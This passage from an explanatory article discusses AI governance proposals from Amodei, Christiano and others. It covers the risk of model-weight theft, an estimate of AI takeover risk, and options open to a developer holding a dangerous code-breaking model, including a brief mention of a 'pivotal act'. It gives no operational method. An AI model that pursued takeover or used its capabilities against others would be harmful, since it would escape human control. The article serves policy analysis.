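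Critics attacked the proposal from both sides. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the off switch, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports. Yudkowsky raised the same question about the emitters, and a law can address it only through courts, elections and limits on what the officials may do. Representative Greg Casar thinks the proposal is too weak. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, according to Common Dreams.

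The president could veto either law. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives after the November elections. The 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster look attainable, but overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat agreed, that would require about 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as forcing companies to protect their models from theft, could pass with support from both parties.

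### Christiano's case for security first

Theft is central to the plan Christiano set out in November in the Hinton Lectures, a series hosted by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about even if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes people will be more careful, but still considers the risk exceptionally high. His remedies range from transparency and shared safety standards to international coordination, according to Christiano and Wiblin. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later, when stopping matters most. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

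In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano said that companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models' weights and their research secrets. Otherwise, he said, China could steal a superintelligence while its makers were still developing it, and the makers could no longer risk slowing down, even if they saw it going wrong.

Suppose a developer is four months ahead and wants to spend three months testing a dangerous model. If thieves have a 20% chance of stealing the model each month, there is a 49% chance that they will have it before the tests end. If better security cut the monthly chance to 2%, the total would fall to 6%. The same lead therefore allows a developer much more caution if the model is hard to steal. Security makes restraint easier but doesn't ensure it, because it also gives more time to a developer that would rather use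 the model against its rivals.

Christiano and Amodei have different aims, but their plans overlap. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Christiano fears that those states could get the technology anyway if security is weak. Neither the lectures nor the interview commits a company to anything, but two weeks after the interview appeared, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model, partly to protect its weights better.

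### What can one developer do without force?

An agreement may take years to reach, but the company in the invented case has perhaps a few months before its rivals catch up with its model, which can break into nearly any network. The company could still warn the public, give evidence to its government, share defences or delay its own work.

#### Warn

A public warning costs little money, but it may frighten customers and invite regulation. It can also shorten the company's lead, because rivals learn from it that the capability exists.

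A company's warning is also easy to doubt unless the company announces a sacrifice of its own along with it. In late November Alexandr Wang, who had co-written the proposal for deterrence by sabotage and now leads AI at Meta, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. Common Dreams reports that Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so.

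#### Give evidence to a government

A private demonstration reveals less to competitors than a public warning, and companies already have some ways to make one. According to the consultancy EY, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation made voluntary agreements with several developers on 5 May to examine their models before release. The president's order on screening models followed in June. In the autumn, AI companies privately reported weaknesses in encryption.

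A company with a general solver could give unusually good evidence of what its system can do while keeping the method secret. An official could create a new encryption key, publish only the public half and ask the company to find the private half. If the company sent it back within an hour, the official could check it in seconds. The company couldn't prove in the same way that the system was safe, since nobody can check alignment so easily.

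A company that shows officials what its model can do gives up some control over the product. Officials may restrict the model, as they did with Fable and Mythos in June, or demand it for their own use. The company's technical lead over its rivals needn't shrink unless the government passes on what it learns. But the government becomes able to stop a pivotal act, and may prefer to carry one out itself.

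#### Share defences

Project Glasswing is the main example of sharing defences, and in June Anthropic offered Mythos to another 150 organisations, according to Fortune (2026). Each time the developer adds a partner, it pays for computing, gives up sales and risks a leak. Its model remains as good as before, but once a partner fixes a flaw, neither the developer nor a rival can exploit it. Sharing therefore reduces the advantage the developer would have as an attacker. For a company that never meant to attack, this is mostly a gain, because a careless competitor that catches up later will find fewer flaws to exploit.

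This works less well for a general solver, because a fix for one cipher doesn't help if the solver breaks every cipher of the same kind. The company could tell people which systems to stop trusting and help them go back to delivering keys by hand, but it couldn't give them a new form of public-key encryption that its own solver couldn't break. It could share the solver's other benefits by finding better schedules and proofs for anyone who asked, without letting them use it on keys.

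#### Delay

Delay harms a company most because, as Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, holding back gives rivals time to win customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI accepted some delay in the summer, when it paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. But since 2025 its safety framework has allowed it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One careless company could therefore lead a more careful one to weaken its precautions.

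Anthropic's announcement of 30 November is stronger evidence of restraint than its earlier decision to withhold Mythos, which it could still use for its own research. The company moved pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. InfoCom says dozens of technical staff have already moved to alignment, security and related work, and more than 100 others will follow. Anthropic also set a 14-day wait before a newly trained frontier model may help with research on later ones. InfoCom describes this wait as planned, while Freedom Bunker says it is already in force.

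The delay to pretraining lasts at least six weeks, which would be more than a third of a four-month lead. Amodei called it "very substantial", since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. But a developer that delays training can lose less time than the length of the delay if it uses the time for research that improves the next run.

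A law that made every American developer wait would largely preserve their ranking, but it would shrink their lead over China, whose models Amodei estimates are six to 12 months behind. If developers had to wait 90 days before using each new model to help build the next, they might lose up to three months per generation, so two generations could use up a six-month lead. Amodei therefore also wants the United States to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so that American companies have time to be careful.

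These export controls could make a global agreement harder to reach. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's September plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development". Wiblin thinks tighter controls would instead strengthen the American position in treaty negotiations. That is plausible if the United States is willing to relax them in return for verified limits on both countries, but China has less reason to accept those limits if the United States intends to keep the controls regardless.
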